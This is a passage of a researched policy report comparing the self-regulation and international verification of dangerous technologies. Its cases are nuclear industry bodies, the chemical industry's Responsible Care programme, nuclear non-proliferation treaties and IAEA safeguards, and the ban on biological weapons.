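INPO can't take all the credit. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its own rules, including those on training and control-room design, and many reactors were new in 1980 and still had faults to fix. Some of the worst performers closed over the next two decades, which raised the industry's average. From the 1990s, competition in electricity markets also gave owners a stronger reason to keep their plants running. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the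 plants' own teams. Since every US operator belongs to INPO, nobody can compare its members with similar companies outside it.

INPO also missed a serious danger at Davis-Besse, the plant that had come close to an accident in 1977. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Less than a centimetre of stainless-steel lining was holding back the cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years, but neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors had recognised it. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the owner objected, and under this commercial pressure the NRC agreed to wait until February. After the discovery, it kept the reactor closed for two years.

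The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), the operators' international body, had less power than INPO. It dates from 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, and like INPO it sends teams of peers to inspect plants. The two bodies remain close, and INPO's president is also vice-chairman of WANO's Atlanta centre (NRC, *Special plenary session transcript*, 2026). But WANO worked across more than 30 countries with no common regulator to back it, and before 2011 it generally gave plants no overall grade. Its reviews concentrated on how staff ran a plant and left the design to the operator and national officials.

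That gap mattered in Japan in March 2011, when a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Its owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had prepared the plant for a wave of less than 6 metres. The company was a member of WANO, and its own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but it had not built higher defences. The Japanese regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so it was not well placed to make the company build them. After the accident, WANO's members agreed to more frequent reviews and extended them to emergency preparations and some design questions.

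### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American public blamed chemical companies in general. King and Lenox cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one company from another. Self-regulation schemes often begin with this kind of distrust. According to Nash, a researcher on environmental codes, trade associations have taken on the role of regulator only in industries that citizens and governments consider unsafe or untrustworthy.

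The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which also helped diplomats prepare a ban on chemical weapons, adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988. Members ratified it the following year and had to take part to stay in the association. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered pollution, accidents, workers' safety, transport, customers' use of the products, and relations with neighbours.

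Most of the practices concerned what a company should do, and the codes set no pollution limits. The pollution code asked companies to keep reducing waste, but each company chose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive.

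In theory the association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but in more than ten years it never did. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was part of the reason, because it limits the penalties that companies in one industry can impose on each other. The association relied instead on meetings where leading companies could advise the slower ones, or shame them.

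The scheme also covered only about 130 of the roughly 1,500 companies in King and Lenox's sample in 1990, though these were large and owned about a third of the plants. The other companies could free-ride on any improvement in the industry's reputation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) lists this problem among the main obstacles to such schemes.

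### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox examined 3,606 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that companies had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry. This avoids blaming a company simply for being large or for making products that are dirty to manufacture.

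Companies were more likely to belong to the scheme if they were dirtier than expected, operated in a dirtier branch of the industry, or were large or well known. After the scheme began, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between individual companies. That test could use only the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that they found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members.

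The first finding is an example of *adverse selection*, in which a scheme attracts the members it has most reason to avoid. Suppose the public trusts any company with the Responsible Care logo. A dirty company then gains much more from the logo than a clean one with a good reputation, because outsiders can no longer tell the two apart, and after an accident it can say that it was following accepted practice. If the association doesn't check applicants or expel poor performers, the logo will become a less reliable sign of good performance. A second problem, moral hazard, arises when a company makes less effort after joining because it feels less pressure from critics.

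Dirty companies may also have had a good reason to join, since they had the most to learn. King and Lenox found no evidence that dirty companies were rushing to join later or that clean ones were leaving, so the mix of members did not seem to be getting steadily worse.

Adverse selection also makes the scheme's effect hard to measure. If members pollute more, joining may have caused it, or heavier polluters may be more likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the two explanations with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied.

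Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical, which might become more willing to join Responsible Care because of local political pressure on its plant in New Jersey. Membership would then also cover Dow's plant in Louisiana, where nothing had changed. If many plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner or dirtier than similar plants whose owners did not join, membership is the likely cause.

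By this method, plants whose owners belonged to the scheme emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners did not. Pollution at all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress. The result assumes that pressure in New Jersey does not affect Louisiana in any other way. That assumption could fail if Dow moved its best engineers to New Jersey, or if it used what it learned there in Louisiana. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The draft, which used fewer plants, mostly found no difference between members and non-members, though some versions of the analysis found an increase of 7–9%. None of these averages supports the claim that membership reduced pollution.

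In a companion study of 2,963 plants, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated, however, that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched each member's plant with a similar one outside the scheme, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents. Even the lower estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

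A likely reason for the difference is who bears the harm. An explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, so the company has good reason to follow advice on preventing one, and advice alone may be enough. Toxic emissions mostly harm other people, and reducing them can cost the company money it never gets back, so advice alone may not reduce them.

### Outside certification

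Critics had long complained that nobody could check the companies' own reports. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but these were not audits and did not look for breaches of the law. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how a campaign group telephoned members' plants to ask for information the programme required them to share. In 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide it.

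In 2002 the association decided to require certification by independent auditors. The rule took effect in 2005, and every member had to complete a first round by the end of 2007. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that industry representatives had already cited the change in reply to King and Lenox's findings. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that King later argued that effective programmes need both outside pressure and impartial checks, and it credits his research with helping to improve Responsible Care.

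The evidence that certification helped is weak. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, before and after the change, and found no discernible average effect on members' emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Safety may have had less room to improve by then, since the draft of that study suggests that companies outside the scheme had caught up.

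The result for pollution may have been disappointing because the auditors certified a company's management system, checking that the company had plans and procedures and reviewed them. A company can pass such an audit without reducing its emissions. Companies also had to renew the certificate only every three years.

Responsible Care varied even more outside the United States. *Voluntary Codes*, a study of private governance, notes that such codes were strict in Canada, but that in many countries a company could belong to the national chemical association without joining the scheme.

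### What the comparison can isolate

Both industries had suffered a disaster that damaged every company's reputation, and both had written detailed codes. A shared reputation was therefore not enough to make members behave better. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs explicit penalties, imposed by outsiders who know enough to judge. The two industries' experience with inspection fits that view. INPO's evaluators described Peach Bottom's failings accurately for more than two years while the company resisted, and introducing auditors in the chemical industry had no clear effect on emissions. Finding a fault made little difference where the company could ignore it without serious consequences. William Reilly, who co-chaired the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, seems to have drawn the same lesson. According to Claims Journal, he told reporters that the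 oil industry might copy INPO, but only in addition to strong federal regulation.

The industries also differed in many other ways, some of which may matter as much as the penalties. There were a few dozen nuclear operators and well over a thousand chemical companies, so the nuclear executives could all meet in one room and could tell who was responsible for a problem. In INPO's early years, most nuclear operators were regional monopolies that could pass the cost of safety on to their customers, whereas a chemical company that spent more on safety than its rivals risked losing business. Nuclear plants are also similar enough to be graded on one scale, while chemical companies vary so much that a maker of industrial gases has little to learn from a maker of synthetic fibres.

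Nuclear operators' private interests were also closer to the public's. A reactor that shuts down less often is usually safer, and it produces more electricity to sell. The chemical companies had better results on accidents than on pollution, which suggests that shared interests of this kind can partly substitute for penalties.

The evidence on Responsible Care is stronger than the evidence on INPO because it compares members with similar companies outside the scheme, while the case for INPO rests largely on the industry's improvement over time. By that easier test, Responsible Care would also look like a success, since the chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the years King and Lenox studied.

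## Nuclear weapons: from the Baruch Plan to inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close Peach Bottom because American law gave it authority over every power reactor in the country. Nobody has such authority over states, so governments that want to stop one another from building nuclear weapons have to agree on what the rule is, who checks compliance, and what happens to a state that breaks the rule. In 1946 they discussed international ownership of the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry but could not agree. Under the more modest system they built later, most states have promised not to make nuclear weapons and run their own plants under international inspection.

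### The plans of 1946

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee turned to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company. The best-known of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. That March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

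The consultants believed that inspection alone would not work. The same uranium and many of the same plants can be used to produce electricity or bombs, so an inspector in a national plant would have to guess at the owner's intentions. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations (UN) that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant with a military use. Inspection would then be much simpler, because a country running such a plant would be breaking the rule whatever the plant's stated purpose.

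States could still run power stations under licence, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or made unfit for weapons. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its materials and facilities in stages, and would go on making bombs until the Authority existed.

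Denaturing was the plan's weak point. Other scientists criticised it as soon as the plan became public, and it has never worked well enough to rely on. The consultants also did not say what would happen to the existing bombs, probably deliberately, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the episode's lessons for later technologies. Some supporters wanted to destroy the bombs, and others wanted the UN to have them.

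President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch presented it on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates that they had come to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He had changed the plan considerably. The original relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the episode. Baruch wanted swift and certain penalties, possibly including atomic attack, that no state could veto. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan.

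| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | An international authority owns and runs them, including mines | The authority runs the most dangerous, while private companies mine and refine | States keep them but may not make weapons |
| First step | States set up the authority | A survey of raw materials, including the Soviet Union's | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
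| American bombs | A phased handover, with details left open | The US gives them up once controls are working | The US destroys them within three months |
| Penalties | Mainly early warning to other states | Swift punishment | Each state punishes offenders under its own law |
| Security Council veto | Left open | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could block any such plan in the Security Council, so its abstention effectively ended the plan. It tested its own bomb in August 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952 (Signore Galilei, *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes*, 2026). The world's stock grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

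### Why the Baruch Plan failed

One explanation is that Stalin would have rejected any plan, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians mostly take this view. By August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb, he did not want foreign inspectors in the country, and he thought he could catch up in an arms race. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project, but added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his own bombs either. Stalin may therefore have refused partly because he expected the Americans to keep their bombs.

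A second explanation is the American terms, especially their order. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits at the start, when the United States had given up almost nothing and could still walk away. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Gromyko's proposed order favored the Soviet Union just as heavily, since the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

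Baruch's central demand was that no country be able to veto punishment for violations, which several critics, including Acheson, thought was a mistake. If a great power broke the agreement, the others could respond without the Security Council's permission anyway, and the only serious response was the threat of war. Baruch had little room to compromise because he had told the American public so often that the demand was essential.

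Many American officials didn't much want an agreement on international control. They thought their monopoly would last for years and that the bomb made up for their smaller army in Europe after the war. Baruch's team supported international control only on terms that required the United States to give up little, and lost interest when the Soviet Union refused those terms.

The timing was also bad. In the weeks before the consultants finished their report, news broke of a Soviet atomic spy ring, the Soviet Union missed a deadline for leaving Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. A deeper problem was that only the United States had the bomb. Equal limits would have been a large sacrifice for the United States and a permanent handicap for the Soviet Union, which had never built one. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a deal would have been easier between equals. This fits with later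 events, as the two countries agreed on their first limits on long-range weapons in 1972, when both had large arsenals.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and that better preparation in Washington would probably not have saved it. In their account, the hardest obstacle was a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown a likely enemy where the Soviet Union's most important sites were. They warn that this is a single case and that much less is known about Soviet decisions than American ones, so there is less evidence for the claim that Stalin would have refused any proposal.

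They also draw a more hopeful lesson, that a frightening enough technology can turn a radical proposal into official policy, at least for a time. They add that control is easier when people can cleanly separate dangerous uses from peaceful ones. They list several ways AI differs from nuclear technology, the first being that private companies develop most AI.

### The bargain of 1957 and 1970

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would help countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and check that they did not misuse the help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 and is now the usual model for proposals to inspect AI development. It does not own mines or run power stations. In its early years it inspected only the plants and materials that governments had placed under its supervision, often because a foreign supplier required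 it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, made these checks much broader. It recognises as nuclear powers the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China (Business Today, *Iran moves to fast track exit from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty*). All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA *safeguards*, the accounting and inspections the agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and every member agrees to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

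The Non-Proliferation Treaty's terms are unequal, and India gave this as a reason for staying out. Many other countries still found the treaty attractive, because a government that gave up the bomb also gained some assurance that its neighbours had done so.

The International Atomic Energy Agency makes its agreements with governments. A private company that owns a reactor reports to its own government, which passes the figures on to the agency and is answerable if they are wrong.

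### How safeguards work

For a country without nuclear weapons, the standard procedure has five parts.

1. *Declaration.* The government lists all its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of every plant that will handle it. Inspectors check the list and visit the plants.
2. *Material accounting.* The operator records what enters and leaves each part of the plant and, usually once a year, measures everything inside. The opening stock plus deliveries, minus shipments and the closing stock, should come to zero. The agency calls any difference "material unaccounted for".
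3. *Seals and cameras.* Inspectors seal containers and install cameras, so they do not have to measure everything again at each visit. If a seal breaks or a camera stops working, they lose what the agency calls continuity of knowledge.
4. *Inspection.* Inspectors compare the operator's books with the government's reports, count items, take their own measurements and send samples to laboratories.
5. *Referral.* If the agency cannot resolve a problem, its board of 35 states can find the country in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions. The five permanent members of the Council are the same five recognised nuclear powers, and each of them has a veto.

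#### What accounting can miss

Accounting works well at an ordinary power station, where the fuel comes in solid assemblies that an inspector can count. It is much harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. Suppose such a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, about what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant for, and the overall measurement error is 1%. The yearly balance is then uncertain by

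8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg.

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so the uncertainty is ten times the amount it is trying to detect.

Suppose that 80 kg is one standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results scatter, and that the agency accepts one false alarm in 20 years to avoid accusing honest operators. It must then ignore any apparent loss below about 1.645 × 80 = 132 kg. If the operator steals 8 kg, the chance of an alarm that year rises from 5% to about 6%. If the agency punished operators based on the accounts alone, it would punish an honest one almost as often as one who had taken enough for a bomb. It could be 95% sure of an alarm only if the operator stole at least 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs.

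Measuring more often helps inspectors detect a sudden theft. In one month the plant handles about 667 kg, so a 1% error is 6.7 kg, and on the same assumptions inspectors would have a 95% chance of noticing a loss of 22 kg. But an operator who took 0.7 kg a month would have 8 kg after a year and would probably escape notice. The agency therefore does not rely on accounting at large reprocessing plants, but keeps inspectors there whenever the plant is running, with its own cameras and instruments.

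### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT at the start, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha, where they found the declared material in order. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings close to the ones they usually visited.

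The inspectors had verified what Iraq declared, as the rules required, but they had little chance of finding material it had not declared. The agency could in principle request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had no information to justify a request. In 1990 Iraq had also started a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under safeguards, but the war interrupted it.

The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that join must also declare their uranium mines, their nuclear research and the manufacture of important equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors may visit more places, sometimes with only two hours' notice, and may wipe surfaces to check for traces of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean away. By the mid-2020s around 140 states had brought the protocol into force. Joining is voluntary, so a government planning to cheat can decline,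 though its refusal gives other states a reason to watch it more closely.

### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency until 1992. It told them it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, on one occasion. The agency's analysis of samples showed that it had done so several times, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it admitted. In early 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two waste sites. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

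North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the treaty in June 1993, a day before it took effect, and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production. That deal collapsed in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred the matter to the Security Council within weeks. The Council imposed no sanctions over the weapons programme until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

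The agency had failed to detect a breach in Iraq but detected one early in North Korea, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had done at Peach Bottom. This time, however, there was no regulator with the power to shut the plant. China did not want its neighbour to collapse, and military action was very dangerous because Seoul lay within range of North Korean artillery.

#### The right to leave

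Under Article 10 of the NPT, a member may leave with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. Most arms treaties have a similar clause. The United States used one in 2002 to leave a treaty that limited missile defences, and another in 2019 to leave a treaty banning intermediate-range land-based missiles, after accusing Russia of breaking it.

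Many governments would never join the NPT without a right to leave. But the treaty also entitles members to peaceful nuclear technology, so a country can build most of what it needs for a weapon as a member in good standing and then leave. The required three months' notice is a useful warning only if the country needs longer than that to finish a weapon. The Security Council declared in 2009 that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving, but it did not take away the right to leave.

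### Iran

In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and years of sanctions followed. In a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, a level suited to power stations, and to accept much closer inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left in 2018. Iran gradually stopped observing the deal's limits, and from 2021 it enriched some uranium to 60%, not far from the 90% that weapons usually need.

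The inspectors could still measure Iran's stock of enriched uranium. The agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% on 13 June 2025. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb, and the agency counts 25 kg as enough for one. If Iran had enriched it further, the stock would have been enough for about ten bombs.

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in later that month. On 12 June, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran had also just declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The inspectors never got there, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

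Inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily before the attacks. Iran has since kept them out of its enrichment sites, and a second war began in February 2026. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Of the board's 35 members, 23 voted in favour and Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* in Al-Ahed News, a partisan Lebanese outlet. Russia and China can each veto Security Council action, so the referral may lead to nothing.

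On 13 November the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that he could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that the agency has lost track of about 8,600 kg of uranium at lower levels of enrichment. This does not prove that Iran is making a bomb, and Grossi had said in October that there was no sign of Iran repairing the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors could return to the damaged sites only after the war had ended permanently and Iran's other conditions had been met.

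Iran argues that it does not owe full inspections to an agency whose findings have twice preceded an attack. Iran has an obvious interest in making this argument, and it concealed nuclear work long before anyone bombed it. Still, the inspection system has a real weakness, because an accurate declaration tells the agency's member states where a country keeps its most valuable facilities, and some of those states may be its enemies. Zaidi and Dafoe found the same trade-off between transparency and security in the Baruch Plan negotiations of 1946, and other governments may now weigh it more heavily when they decide how much to disclose.

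Some Iranian politicians want to leave the NPT. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes a parliamentary spokesman saying that the treaty had neither benefited Iran nor protected it from attack. In mid-November 2026 a senior member of parliament called leaving a serious national demand, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), but Iran had not given notice of withdrawal.

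### Why so few countries have the bomb

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do. China tested its first bomb in 1964, before the NPT existed. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea is the only country to have joined it, left and built a bomb. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons they had inherited.

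By that measure the treaty looks very successful, but there are other explanations for why so few countries have the bomb. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, so they had less need for one. It also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end secret weapons work in the 1970s. After India's first test in 1974, supplier countries restricted exports of sensitive equipment, which made a bomb slower and more expensive to build. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, although the first attack may have encouraged Iraq to continue in secret. Kennedy's fear may also have been exaggerated, because many countries that could have built a bomb did not much want one.

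Membership of the NPT is weak evidence that the treaty stopped countries from building nuclear weapons. Whereas Responsible Care drew in the heavier polluters, the NPT appealed most to countries that did not plan to build a bomb, which makes its record look better. Sweden, for instance, had largely abandoned its weapons programme by the time the treaty came into force.

Still, the treaty probably helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It gave the United States and other nuclear suppliers a common standard for deciding which countries to help. Governments could have given up the bomb without a treaty, but inspections made it easier for them to convince their rivals that they were not building weapons. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run suspicious nuclear programmes, set up a joint inspectorate in 1991 and joined the NPT later that decade.

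### The 2026 review conference

Members meet roughly every five years to review the NPT. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that diplomats from 130 states negotiated in New York for four weeks in spring 2026 without agreeing on a final document. The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it, but Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites.

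A final document at a Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference needs every member's consent, and members last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Negotiators at the 2026 conference tried to save the document by removing concerns about North Korea's programme and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate new limits, but it still failed, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

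Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each of the three failures to a single regional dispute and argues that future conferences should not focus on such disputes, even if they cannot ignore them. The latest failure changed nobody's legal obligations, and the treaty and its inspections continue whether or not the members agree on a statement about them.

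### The end of limits on American and Russian weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first limits on nuclear arms in 1972, and more treaties followed. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025. The end of the Cold War explains much of the fall, but the treaties let each side count the other's weapons as it reduced its own.

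The last of them, New START (2010), allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) recounts. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century.

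President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer, because he wanted a new treaty that included China. Six months later there was still no dialogue, and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

The American objection is that a treaty with Russia alone does not limit China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020. But the United States and Russia hold about 90% of the world's warheads, so letting their limits lapse removed far more weapons from control than China has ever had.

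On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen, China, declared that nobody can win a nuclear war, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by its director, Daryl Kimball, points out that the same three governments, with Britain and France, had signed a stronger statement in 2022, and that no negotiations on limits have begun. Kimball wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia work on a successor to New START. A freeze would cover China, but it would also hold China's arsenal at a small fraction of the American and Russian ones, which gives China much the same reason to refuse as the Soviet Union had when it rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946.

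## Biological and chemical weapons: one treaty without inspections, one with them

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal. Biological and chemical weapons production is harder to tell apart from ordinary industry. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a pesticide factory has much of the equipment needed to make nerve gas. Specialists call such equipment *dual-use technology*.

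Most states have joined the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no means of checking whether its members complied. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1997, with an international inspectorate that visits private factories. Comparing the two gives some idea of what verification adds to a legal ban.

### A ban without inspectors

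The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological and chemical weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. They had nine months to destroy any they held or convert them to peaceful use.

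The treaty has no list of forbidden organisms. It relies on the *general purpose criterion*, which the analyst Richard Guthrie explains in *The BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), a report from the Geneva talks. Everything relevant is forbidden unless it is held for a permitted purpose, in suitable types and amounts. This lets a vaccine laboratory keep a flask of anthrax but forbids an army to keep a tonne. The ban also covers diseases that nobody has discovered yet. The drawback is that anyone checking compliance has to judge the owner's intentions, which Oppenheimer and the other consultants of 1946 had wanted nuclear inspectors to avoid.

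Members of the Biological Weapons Convention must outlaw biological weapons at home and consult one another about problems. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. No agency collects compulsory declarations or inspects laboratories. UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention* records that members agreed in 1986 to exchange information that might reduce suspicion. For decades, fewer than half of them did so in any given year.

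Only one member, Russia, has ever lodged a formal complaint. In October 2022 it accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the council's other ten members abstained.

### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk deaths

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official sponsors, greatly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian organisation for making medicines and vaccines. Its scientists worked with military laboratories to turn anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases into weapons. At its height the whole programme may have employed 60,000 people.

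Some people who worked in the Soviet programme later said their superiors had told them the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but without inspections Soviet officials could not confirm this, even if they had wanted to. The lack of verification therefore made it easier both to cheat and to justify cheating.

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, and in March 1980 the US government asked for an explanation under the convention. The Soviet government again blamed contaminated meat. The United States had no right to inspect the laboratory, and it did not take the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

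Matthew Meselson, a biologist and weapons expert, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. In the early 1990s he led a team that visited the city, interviewed victims' families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died along the same line beyond the city. The team counted at least 66 deaths and concluded that the wind had carried spores, probably less than a gram, from the laboratory. By then, President Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

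Sverdlovsk gave other governments good reason to suspect a breach, but they learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute. He defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty came into force. Britain and the United States then pressed Moscow privately. Russia agreed to visits in 1992, but these stopped within a few years, before outsiders had seen its main military laboratories. Other governments still cannot be sure that Russia closed the whole programme.

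### How the verification protocol failed

In 1995 the convention's members began to negotiate a protocol, an addition to the treaty, under which they would declare certain sites and accept visits to them. It would also have let members request an investigation of a suspicious site. Supporters wanted a government that was thinking of building a weapon to be less confident of keeping it secret, though they did not expect routine visits to find a hidden one.

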